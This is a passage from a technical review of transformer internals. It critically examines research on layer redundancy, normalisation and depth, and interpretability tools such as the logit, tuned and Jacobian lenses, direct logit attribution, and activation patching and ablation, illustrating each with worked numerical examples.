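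Similar layers could still be useful. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because such layers average out each other's errors. If so, removing one layer from an 80-layer model would raise the depth-related part of the loss by only 1.3 per cent, while removing half the layers would double it. Averaging helps only if the errors differ, which is consistent with the finding by Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, that added layers improve performance only when they behave differently from the existing ones, with diminishing returns.

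### Removing layers by angle

In 2024, Men and colleagues (in ShortGPT) and Gromov and colleagues used the cosine or angle between streams to choose which layers to remove. According to Csordás and colleagues, Gromov's team found that removing half of a model's layers did little harm on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but considerable harm on mathematics.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to newer models. They measured the angular distance

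d = arccos(cosine between the two streams) / π

and separately removed single layers without retraining. In DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 13B, many layers beyond the eighteenth could go with little effect on MMLU. In DeepSeek-7B the angular distance was below 0.2 in that range, which they describe as highly similar. But 0.2 on this scale is 36 degrees, and an orthogonal write would need to be 73 per cent as long as the stream to turn it that far. "Below 0.2" therefore covers substantial changes as well as negligible ones.

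Removal and norm-based measures can disagree in both directions. Llama 3.1 70B's late layers have low update ratios but strongly affect the output probabilities. A multiple-choice test can miss that effect because its score depends only on which answer ranks first. A layer can also be indispensable even though it barely rotates the residual stream at nearly every token. In Llama 2 7B, the layer that writes massive activations writes them at only one or two tokens, which hardly affects an average angle, but setting four of those values to zero destroys the model's predictions.

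Removing layers singly also cannot establish that they are jointly dispensable, since other layers may do similar work or compensate for the loss.

### Whether pre-norm is to blame

Sun, Song and colleagues call the weakness of deep layers the curse of depth and attribute it to pre-norm. Their best evidence comes from two 130-million-parameter models that differ only in where the normalisation is placed. The layers that were similar and easy to remove were the late ones in the pre-norm model and the early ones in the post-norm model.

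The theoretical argument is about the derivative of a block. Because the block adds its write to the stream, this derivative is the identity matrix plus a second term, which normalisation divides by the stream's scale factor. As the stream grows, the second term shrinks and the block comes closer to passing its input through unchanged. This follows only if the writes grow more slowly than the stream. If both become ten times as long, the derivative stays the same. In GPT-2 XL they grow at about the same rate over much of the depth, so a growing norm by itself is not evidence of the curse.

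There is also a gap in the mathematics. The paper derives

σ_ℓ² ∝ (1 + 1/σ₁)(1 + 1/σ₂) … (1 + 1/σ_{ℓ−1})

where σ_ℓ is the standard deviation of the stream entering layer ℓ, and concludes that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially. The argument that deep layers become nearly useless relies on the exponential case. But if σ grew exponentially, the factors would approach 1 so quickly that their product would stay bounded, so the formula itself rules that case out. Norms do grow exponentially in many trained models, but training has enlarged the writes there, which the derivation does not take into account.

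The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies each layer's normalised input by 1/√ℓ. It is not obvious why this should strengthen late layers, because it can reduce their update ratios. In the earlier example of 48 orthogonal writes of length 1, the last write has an update ratio of 14 per cent. If LayerNorm Scaling shortens each write in proportion to its input, that ratio falls to 6 per cent. Any benefit to late layers must therefore come from how the scaling affects training.

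Sun, Song and colleagues report lower perplexity with LayerNorm Scaling at every model size they tried, for example 25.76 instead of 26.73 at 130 million parameters and 15.71 instead of 17.02 at one billion. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss was 2.50 instead of 2.69. Scaled initialisation, a common technique that starts training with smaller weights, gave about 70 per cent of the perplexity gain at 130 million parameters. Combining it with LayerNorm Scaling did slightly worse than LayerNorm Scaling alone.

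They also report that most layers of the scaled 130-million-parameter model are at an angular distance above 0.6 from their neighbours. Taken literally, that is an angle of more than 108 degrees, so most layers would have to add a vector that points backward relative to the residual stream and is longer than it. The plotted distances may be scaled differently from the formula, and readers can't convert them to angles without knowing the scale.

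*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) reported less favourable results from an independent test of LayerNorm Scaling, using models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained on 200 and 400 billion tokens. The method lowered the validation loss from 2.18 to 2.16 in the smaller model but raised it from 1.96 to 1.97 in the larger one. LayerNorm Scaling also lowered the depth score, an average of layer numbers weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. Sun, Song and colleagues trained their one-billion-parameter model on only 8.9 billion tokens, so the advantage they found may fade with longer training.

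Results from very deep models are also hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-norm makes extra depth useless. In experiments with up to 512 layers, *LayerRoPE* found that ordinary pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512, while LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. The paper proposes a competing design, but it tuned the learning rate separately for every method and depth.

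Pre-norm may encourage weak late layers, but training can also change how much a pre-norm model uses them, without any change of architecture. Kapl and colleagues studied models that start shallow and grow during training by copying layers from the middle of the network. On a task that requires tracking variables, the conventionally trained 1.7-billion-parameter model was near its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas the grown models improved until the last layer. The best grown model scored 18.59 on arithmetic word problems, compared with 13.75 for the conventionally trained model, at the same validation loss. Csordás and colleagues found weaker evidence of a similar effect. In a few examples they inspected by hand, models trained on arithmetic used more of their layers for the answer when they did not also have to learn to predict the question.

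### Making each write a controlled rotation

Figliolia and Millidge's norm-agnostic network (NAG) fixes the update ratio directly. It stores the direction of the stream and its norm separately. At each layer it removes the part of the write that points along the stream, rescales the rest to the stream's length and multiplies it by two factors. One is a learned number α for the layer, and the other, m, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the direction of the stream. Because the write is orthogonal,

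tan θ = αm

whatever the norm of the stream. The separate norm still grows, but only the output uses it, where a larger value makes the predictions more confident.

Figliolia and Millidge compared this design with ordinary models of 18 to 40 layers, each with 900 million parameters, 150 million of them active for any token. This design had lower training loss at every depth. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, rose from 50.8 to 51.7 per cent with 18 layers and from 51.5 to 53.4 per cent with 40. Results on other tests were mixed, and all the models are small.

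Of the starting values for α that Figliolia and Millidge tried, 1/√ℓ worked best. Orthogonal writes of equal length produce the same decline in an ordinary stream, so a share that initially shrinks with depth is not harmful in itself. The design adds control over the angle for each token and the freedom to learn a different α. With this design, the sum of the angles turned grew roughly in proportion to depth, while in ordinary models it grew more slowly than that. This confirms that late layers still turn the stream, but it is weak evidence that those layers do more useful work, because the sum includes rotations that later layers undo.

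### Letting each layer weight earlier writes

Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace the running sum altogether. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l in the full version as

a_l = α_{l,0} v₀ + α_{l,1} v₁ + … + α_{l,l−1} v_{l−1}

where v₀ is the embedding and the other vectors are earlier writes. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Each layer calculates them by comparing a learned vector with a normalised copy of every earlier write. In a pre-norm model every earlier write has weight 1, whereas here a late layer can give an old write a large weight and ignore many recent ones. The result is an average, so it can't be longer than the longest vector in it. Length still matters, however, because the vectors in the average are not themselves normalised. At equal weights, a write of norm 10 contributes ten times as much as one of norm 1.

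Storing every earlier write takes a lot of memory. The block version needs less because it adds the writes within each group as usual and weights only the group totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses this version with groups of eight writes, or four layers. The model also applies a learned gain to the normalised copies. This gain can let differences in norm affect the weights again, but keeping it improved performance.

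Chen and colleagues report that the block version matches an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. In a 48-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, it raised the MMLU score from 73.5 to 74.6 and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 36.9 to 44.4. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the second gain amounts to about 15 more correct answers, and much of it could be due to chance.

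Results from a competing group suggest that Attention Residuals gives a real but modest improvement. Zheng and colleagues trained models with 12, 24 and 36 layers on 10 billion tokens, and the full version lowered validation loss by 0.037, 0.037 and 0.029 respectively. They had little reason to overstate these gains, since they were promoting their own design, which did slightly better. The improvement did not grow with depth, as we would expect it to if the main benefit were to counter the shrinking share of late writes, but the models also differed in width. Zheng and colleagues also found that output sizes varied considerably across Transformer layers in the block version, whereas Chen and colleagues report that Attention Residuals makes them more uniform.

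Full Attention Residuals have no running stream to divide a write by, and a write's share can be large at layer 20 and almost zero at layer 21. The nearest equivalent of the update ratio is the norm of the weighted write, α_{l,i}v_i, divided by the norm of a_l, for each pair of layers. One also needs to check which design a released model uses. Raschka, in an explainer also called *Attention Residuals*, notes that the published Kimi Linear model uses ordinary addition, even though the 48-billion-parameter experiment had the same base architecture.

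## Reading predictions from intermediate layers with the logit lens

The norm of a write measures how far a block moves the residual stream, but not which next token the model is moving towards. To find that out, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied the last steps of GPT-2 to the streams of earlier layers, a method now known as the logit lens. It takes four steps:

1. Record the residual stream h at one token position after some layer.
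2. Apply the model's final normalisation layer.
3. Multiply by the output matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit.
4. Apply the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities.

lens(h) = softmax(W · Norm_final(h))

At the last layer the result is the model's own prediction, so comparing the two is an easy test of the code.

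In GPT-2 XL, the intermediate predictions gradually approached the final one and were often close to it well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the middle layers predicted "oreceptor" and later layers predicted "oregressive". Some words became the top prediction only in the very last layers, as "plasma" did when a text repeated a phrase about plasma.

Transformer blocks add to the stream instead of replacing it, which makes it easy for a model to keep the same directions throughout. The logit lens depends on these shared directions. If each layer rotated its input first, the model could still compute the same function, but applying the output matrix to its intermediate streams would give meaningless results. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the lens as the full model with every later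 write set to zero. This is an extreme intervention, and the model may never have been trained to produce sensible output under it.

### Skipping or repeating the normalisation

Suppose the stream at layer 10 points in the same direction as the final stream but is one fifth as long. The logit lens gives the same prediction for both because it normalises each stream separately. If we instead divide both streams by the final stream's scale factor, a gap of 10 logits between two tokens at the last layer becomes a gap of 2 at layer 10. If those are the only two tokens, the top one's probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.88. A plot of these probabilities would show confidence rising with depth even though only the norm had changed.

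Dividing by a positive number never changes the ranking of the tokens, so one might think that skipping the normalisation is harmless if only the top token matters. But the final normalisation layer does more than divide. For LayerNorm, the logit of token t is

logit_t = (g ⊙ w_t) · (h − μ1) / s + w_t · b

where w_t is the token's row of the output matrix, g the learned gain, μ the mean of the stream's coordinates, s the scale factor and b the learned bias. Only s affects all tokens alike. The gain gives some coordinates more weight than others, centring removes an amount that can differ between tokens, and the bias adds a fixed score to each token.

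A two-coordinate stream shows this. Suppose h = (3, 4), the final layer is RMSNorm with gain (2, 1), and the logits of tokens A and B are the first and second coordinates of its output.

| Treatment of the stream | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Normalised without the gain | 0.85 | 1.13 | 0.43 |
| Normalised with the gain | 1.70 | 1.13 | 0.64 |
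| Normalised twice with the gain | 2.35 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Applying the gain moves A ahead of B into first place. In the original plots, nostalgebraist used block outputs after normalisation but before the learned gain and bias, so the top tokens may differ from those that current code would give for the same text.

The last row of the table shows the opposite error, normalising a last hidden state that the library has already normalised. The second division does no harm by itself, since the vector already has a standard length. But the gain is applied twice, so a coordinate with gain 2 counts four times as much as one with gain 1. If all the entries of the gain were equal, the error would have no effect in an RMSNorm model. With unequal gains, it can produce a sudden change at the last layer that could be mistaken for a property of the model.

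Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, guard against this by normalising a vector only if it isn't already the output of a normalisation layer. They used the lens to study why models miscount the letters in a word, and found that components in the last layers lower the probability of the correct count. They say they apply the "corresponding" normalisation, which could mean the normalisation layer of the block they are reading instead of the final one. In most code these layers have different gains and would give different predictions. However, they worked with TransformerLens, which folds the gains into the weights by default. If they kept that default, all the normalisation layers in a model compute the same function, so the choice doesn't matter.

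### What correct normalisation leaves unrepaired

According to the documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software, representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to another. Normalisation removes a stretch that affects all coordinates equally. But if an early layer stores "the next word is a verb" along a different direction from the last layer, the output matrix will decode it incorrectly even when the scale is right.

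The problem is worse in some models than in others. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even when they kept the last transformer layer in place. In BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. In GPT-2, intermediate predictions almost never looked like the input.

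The lens can also be biased towards the same tokens in every text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages. The divergence was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, is only 0.0068 bits. They point out that a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, so one can't treat a sequence of biased lens readings as a belief that improves with evidence.

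One source of this bias is that later writes don't average to zero. If the last ten layers add roughly the same vector to every stream, the output matrix has been trained on streams that include that vector, but the lens leaves it out. Another source is outlier coordinates, such as the two that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces, which dominate the variation between streams. The extreme case is a token with massive activations. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, such a token's normalised stream hardly varies, so the lens must give nearly the same prediction at that token whatever the text.

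### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to learn a correction for each layer. The tuned lens is

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W · Norm_final(A h + b))

where the matrix A and the vector b, together called a translator, are specific to the layer. Training starts from A as the identity matrix and b as zero (the ordinary logit lens) and adjusts them to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final prediction. The target is the model's own output instead of the correct next word, so the translator has no incentive to learn facts about language that the model missed. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

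On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and consistently lower perplexity. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a small loss of accuracy. Translators trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned for conversation. Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions that most influenced the tuned lens from the model's residual stream. Removing them tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too, which is evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses.

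Unlike the logit lens, the tuned lens depends on the scale of the residual stream. Doubling h has no effect on the logit lens (ignoring ε), but in the tuned lens it doubles A h and leaves b unchanged, so b contributes half as much relative to A h. At a token whose norm is a hundred times the usual, b has almost no effect. This will rarely matter for ordinary tokens if their norms are similar, but it is a good reason to evaluate the tuned lens separately at the first position.

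It also matters that the final normalisation layer comes after the translator. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the formula as W(A h + b), without normalisation. A lens built that way could still learn the typical scale at each layer, since A can absorb any constant, but it could not divide each token's stream by that token's own scale factor. Two streams with the same direction but different norms would therefore give different predictions.

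The choice between the two lenses does not always affect the conclusion. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether explanations of open models carry over to closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no significant change. The paper calls this check exploratory, partly because it used a single random seed.

The more serious objection to the tuned lens is that each layer's translator is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, even if the model is still working on an intermediate step at that layer. To answer "what is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands", a model might first represent France and then Paris, but a good tuned lens may show Paris at every layer.

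### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) proposes a lens meant to avoid this. It measures how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the final stream at the same position and at all later ones. For a single prompt, a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this effect to first order. Averaging it over positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix J for each layer, and the lens is

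Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · Norm_final(J h))

The derivatives capture what the later blocks would do with a direction on average, and they are not optimised for agreement with the final prediction. Because the normalisation comes after J, the overall size of J cancels. This is useful because gradients depend on the stream's norm, so J is likely to differ in size between layers for reasons unrelated to content. Comparing raw dot products with the lens directions at two layers, without normalising, would bring that difference back in.

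The paper compares the three lenses by depth. In the early layers, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, so its advantage over the logit lens comes from the vector b alone. The paper concludes that the tuned lens's prediction there doesn't depend on the input. That follows if b is much longer than the residual stream vector, but if the two have similar lengths, the prediction still varies with the input about as much as the logit lens's does. In roughly layers 38 to 58, the Jacobian lens starts to show intermediate steps that the logit lens mostly misses. From about layer 62 to 92, the logit lens also shows useful intermediate steps, while the tuned lens still gives the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three agree.

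These results come from the method's inventors, who tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The Jacobian lens gives noisy and largely uninterpretable predictions in about the first third of the model, and like the other two lenses, it can only show concepts that correspond to a single token.

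None of these lenses shows that the model uses the information they extract. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies the logit lens to models that run the same layers repeatedly. It treats a high score as evidence that the stream is aligned with an answer, and tests separately whether changing the stream changes the result.

### Confidence across depth

A lens probability of 0.9 at layer 20 does not mean that the token is right nine times in ten, because training fits the output matrix and the final gain only to the last layer's residual stream. The gain's overall size affects confidence, since doubling every entry doubles the gaps between logits (apart from the part due to the learned bias). Training doesn't ensure that a size suited to the last layer also suits layer 20.

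Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used the logit lens to measure how well confidence matches accuracy at each layer. They grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, which gives the expected calibration error. In Microsoft's Phi-2, accuracy on multiple-choice questions began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off by layer 26. The calibration error kept growing until about layer 28 and then fell. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B behaved similarly. Joshi and colleagues describe this as the model becoming overconfident and then correcting itself.

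Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, found the pattern in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of news articles to be judged real or fake. Its interpretation is less certain, because the model never uses the layer-28 prediction. These studies show that the final layer's readout is too confident when applied a few layers early.

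Scale alone could produce such a pattern. Suppose a residual stream of norm 300 gives the right answer a lead of 5 logits over its only rival, and so a probability of 0.993. A late block then adds a vector of norm 225, orthogonal to the stream, in directions that the output matrix maps to zero. The norm rises to 375, so the final normalisation layer divides by a factor 1.25 times as large. The lead falls to 4 logits and the probability to 0.982, although the added vector contains no information about either answer. Stolfo and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the final layers, known as entropy neurons, that appear to regulate confidence by writing in such directions.

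Joshi and colleagues tested the role of these directions by removing the smallest 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the output matrix's singular values, which deletes the directions with the weakest direct effect on the logits. The calibration error changed little. But the test removes only that direct effect. Writing to those directions still increases the residual stream's norm and shrinks every logit, so the result doesn't rule out the mechanism. A better test would be to recalculate the last layers' logits with the scale factor from layer 28 and see whether the correction disappears.

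They also found a direction that, when added to the stream, reduced Phi-2's calibration error without harming accuracy. This did not work in Mistral or Llama 2. Random vectors of the same length are an important control here, because any long vector that the output matrix maps to nearly zero would lower the model's confidence.

The curve also depends on which tokens are included in the lens's output. Singh and colleagues note that in the middle layers the top token is often an ordinary word rather than one of the two answer letters, so accuracy over the full vocabulary is near zero there. Restricting the lens to the answer letters would give a figure near 50 per cent at a layer that had no information about the answer. The difference reflects how strongly the layer favours the answer letters over other tokens.

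If a comparison needs meaningful probabilities at every layer, one can fit a temperature for each layer, a single number that divides the layer's logits. This leaves the ranking unchanged. The temperatures should be fitted on texts similar to those in the comparison, but not on the same ones. Llama 3 8B was very well calibrated on one set of original news articles, with an accuracy of 87 per cent and a calibration error of 0.016. When a language model rewrote the articles in the style of other publishers, accuracy fell as low as 37 per cent while confidence stayed high. These results are for the model's final layer, where the lens is exact, and a temperature fitted to an intermediate layer is unlikely to carry over to different texts any better.

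Calibration matters less when a later step of the analysis learns its own thresholds. *LLM Microscope* (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct from the entropy of its lens predictions (how evenly they spread probability over tokens) and related features. Classifiers that used earlier layers did better than those that used only the last layer. This can work even if an entropy of 3 means something different at layer 10 than at layer 20, because the classifier can treat the two layers' entropies as separate features.

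The tuned lens is safer for comparing probabilities directly, since it is trained to match each layer's prediction to the final output. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used it on 12 datasets and five models to track the probability of the token the model finally chose. The curves for certain and uncertain outputs were largely aligned. Because the lens learns to predict the final output, this shows that the answer becomes predictable at similar depths in both cases, but the underlying computation could still differ.

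### Adapting the lens to post-norm models

In a post-norm model, the stream at layer 5 must pass through all the later normalisation layers before it reaches the output matrix. Applying only the last one would leave out the gains of the others.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapt the logit lens to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose neural network is a post-norm transformer with 15 layers. They treat the lens as a model with all later writes set to zero. From the chosen layer on, they zero the attention and MLP writes, keep the normalisation layers and their gains, and recalculate each mean and scale factor for the shortened computation. They also zero the biases of the later normalisation layers, because they count a bias as a constant write. Keeping these biases makes little difference, changing the share of chess puzzles solved by at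 most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

If the model used RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, each normalisation would cancel the scale factor from the one before it, so the whole chain would multiply the stream by the product of all the later gains and then rescale it once. This product can be very different from any single gain. For example, a coordinate with a gain of 1.1 in each of 20 normalisation layers grows by a factor of 6.7 relative to one whose gains are all 1. LayerNorm also centres the vector at every step, which makes the exact result more complicated, but the gains accumulate in the same way.

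The adapted lens gives sensible results. When Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play chess against each other, the Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from 351 for the network's input to 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10 and 2,268 for the full network. The entropy of the predicted moves stayed roughly constant with depth, so the network changes how it ranks the moves without concentrating much more probability on a few of them. In GPT-2, by contrast, the top token's logit tends to climb steadily.

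They also found 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the full network did not. In 63.4 per cent of them, the right move still ranked first after the last attention block, so the final MLP block must have overridden it. A tuned lens might have hidden these cases, because its training penalises any disagreement with the final output. Steering the network away from its preference for safe play recovered 71.7 per cent of the solutions in the actual output, which is hard to explain if they were only an accident of the lens.

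Models such as OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 need no such adaptation, because they do not normalise the stream itself until the end. Gemma 2 also caps its logits before the softmax, and a lens on that model should do the same.

### Direct logit attribution

The lens reads the whole stream at some depth. Direct logit attribution instead splits the final logits into the parts contributed by each write. With uᵢ for the writes (counting the embedding as one of them) and s for the scale factor of the final stream, an RMSNorm model has

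logit_t = (g ⊙ w_t) · u₁ / s + (g ⊙ w_t) · u₂ / s + …

For LayerNorm, one first centres each write and then adds the constant from the bias. Attributing the difference between two tokens' logits is usually best, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change any probability.

All the writes share the same scale factor s. Passing each write separately through the final normalisation layer, as the logit lens does with the stream, is therefore incorrect, because it divides each write by its own scale factor. The table shows both calculations for an invented model with 4,096 coordinates, in which three writes add up to a final stream of norm 640, giving a final scale factor of 10. The third column gives each write's dot product with the gain-weighted difference between the output vectors of the right and the wrong token.

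| Write | Norm | Lead for the right token before division | Divided by the final scale factor | Divided by its own scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Second | 320 | 20 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Third | 512 | −5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Sum | – | 20 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

The right token's actual lead is 2.0, and only the parts calculated with the shared scale factor add up to it. The other calculation also ranks the first write above the second, though the second contributed four times as much. The last column measures how closely each write points towards the right token, regardless of the write's length. This may interest someone looking for a specialised attention head, but it is not a contribution to the logit.

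Subtracting successive logit-lens readings gives a third answer for a layer's contribution. If the first two writes are at right angles, their sum has norm 326 and a scale factor of 5.1, so the lens shows a lead of 4.9 after the second write and 2.0 after the third. The third write seems to have reduced the right token's lead by 2.9 logits, but its direct attribution is only −0.5. The other 2.4 come from the increase in the scale factor from 5.1 to 10, which shrinks the contributions of the earlier writes. Both numbers are correct, but the lens difference compares what the model would predict if it stopped just before or just after the third write, while direct attribution divides up the final lead.

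A write with an attribution of zero can therefore still matter. An entropy neuron's write has no direct effect on any logit, but it lowers all of them through s. Within a single run, once s is known, the logit difference is a linear function of the residual stream, as Datta and colleagues describe it. But s depends on every write, so removing one can change the logits by more or less than its attribution. Attribution also leaves out a write's effects through later blocks.

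An average of attributions over many prompts should use each prompt's own final scale factor, s. A write with a dot product of 20 contributes 2 logits when s is 10 but only 1 when s is 20. Averaging the raw dot products would treat these contributions as equal.

### Models without normalisation layers

These difficulties would disappear if the scale factor were a constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned every size of GPT-2 to work with fixed numbers in place of the scale factors it normally calculates for each token. Validation loss rose only slightly, by 0.03 in GPT-2 XL. This agrees with the results of Kanavalau and colleagues, who removed normalisation from much smaller models during training, and it suggests that token-by-token rescaling is mostly unnecessary in GPT-2 once it is trained.

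In the retrained models, direct logit attribution gives the exact direct effect of removing a write, since removing it no longer changes s. The neurons that regulate confidence in the original GPT-2 were inactive, as expected if they work by changing the scale factor. But attribution patching, a fast way of estimating the effect of an intervention from gradients, was not significantly more accurate without normalisation, so normalisation was probably not the main source of its errors.

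Logit lens readings have a different meaning in such a model. Because every layer uses the same fixed divisor, the difference between two successive readings is exactly the direct attribution of what was written to the stream between them. But the divisor no longer adjusts for the norm of an intermediate stream, so a layer's prediction may look uncertain only because the stream's norm is still small.

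## Patching and ablating activations

Direct logit attribution divides up the logits of a finished run. To find out what the model would have predicted if a component's output had been different, we have to change the activation and run the rest of the model. In activation patching, the replacement comes from another run. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. A researcher runs the model on this altered (corrupted) prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the original (clean) prompt, and measures how far the prediction moves back towards "Mary". Ablation instead removes a component's output by replacing it with zero, an average, or the component's output on unrelated text.

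Patching and ablation both measure a change in the output, so their results have the same units at every layer. But both can alter the norm of the residual stream, and how much this matters depends on where the replacement activation comes from.

| Intervention | Effect on the norm of the stream | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from another run, same layer | Changes it within the range usual at that depth | None for depth |
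| Ablation | Usually shortens it, which enlarges everything else in later blocks' inputs | Frozen normalisation, for some questions |
| Patch from another layer | Sets it to a size usual at a different depth | Rescale the vector |

### Patches within one layer

A patch can replace the whole residual stream vector at one position or only a single write to it. When the whole vector is replaced, the new norm is typical for that depth because the new vector comes from the same layer. If the old vector had norm 300 and the new one has norm 330, a later write at right angles to the stream rotates the new vector about 9 per cent less than it would have rotated the old one. This reflects a real difference between the two runs, so there is no reason to remove it by rescaling.

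Replacing a single write mixes the two runs and can change the stream's norm even if the two writes are equally long. Suppose the rest of the stream has norm 100 and the original write has norm 20. If the cosine between them is 0.2, their sum has norm 105.8. Replacing the write with one of the same length from the other run, at right angles to the rest of the stream, lowers the norm to 102.0. The next normalisation layer then divides by a smaller scale factor, so the unpatched part of the stream reaches the next block 3.8 per cent larger.

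### What ablation does to the scale factor

As in the formula for norm growth, a stream consisting of a write u and the rest q has squared norm ‖q‖² + 2 q·u + ‖u‖². Zero ablation removes the last two terms, so it shortens the stream unless u points far enough against q. In the example, the cosine between u and q would have to be below −0.1. The other kinds of ablation replace the write instead of only removing it. The table continues the example and assumes that the replacement is at right angles to the rest of the stream. The average write is shorter than an individual one because writes from different texts partly cancel. S and S′ are the scale factors before and after the ablation.

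| Replacement for the write | Norm of the replacement | Norm of the stream afterwards | S/S′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100.0 | 1.058 |
| Average write (mean ablation) | 10 | 100.5 | 1.053 |
| Write from an unrelated text (resample ablation) | 20 | 102.0 | 1.038 |

Some ablations have the opposite effect. In Llama 2 7B, a block near the end cancels the massive activations. Ablating it would leave the first token's residual stream with a norm in the thousands, so later writes would hardly change its direction.

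*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that zero isn't a neutral value for a component's content either. If a neuron has the value 3 on true statements and 1 on matching false ones, the value that favours neither is 2. Setting the neuron to 0 on a true statement takes it below 1, so later layers receive a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement would give them. On a false statement, the same ablation strengthens the existing "false" signal. Mean ablation gives 2 if the sample of texts is balanced, though this won't be the midpoint for every pair of statements. Resample ablation gives the neuron's value on the unrelated text.

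According to *How to Think About Activation Patching*, a large drop in performance after an ablation may mean that the researcher has isolated the right components, or merely that the ablation has put the model in a state it never reaches on real text.

### How rescaling hides a loss

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out how much a change in the scale factor can conceal. Take an attention head whose write goes straight to the final normalisation layer, with no later block to respond to it. Let h be the final stream, S its scale factor and w the output vector of the correct token, with the centring and gain merged into it. Ignoring the learned bias, the token's logit is w·h/S. If the ablation changes the head's write by Δ, then

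new logit = w·(h + Δ)/S′ = (S/S′) · (w·h/S + w·Δ/S)

The first term in the brackets is the original logit. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, which is what direct logit attribution predicts using the original scale factor. Subtracting the original logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the change in direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 per cent shrinkage in the stream has offset 58 per cent of the expected drop. The two terms cancel when the ratio is just under 1.035, and at higher ratios removing a helpful head raises the logit of the correct token.

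Rescaling has such a strong effect because it multiplies the whole logit, while the head contributes only a small part of it. The result therefore depends on where the logits' zero point is set. Rushing and Nanda subtracted the average over the vocabulary, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a margin between two tokens, the rescaling term becomes (S/S′ − 1) times the margin. In prompts like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 small's margin for the right name is about 2.57, so a ratio of 1.02 adds only 0.05. Rescaling therefore changes a margin between two plausible answers much less than it changes the correct token's logit.

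### How much of the repair comes from rescaling

Researchers had already found that later components often compensate for an ablated one, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measured it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and resampling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They resampled heads one at a time, using a million tokens of Pythia's training data for the Pythia models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and smaller samples for the other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, including heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later block could compensate. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens ablating a head raised the correct token's logit.

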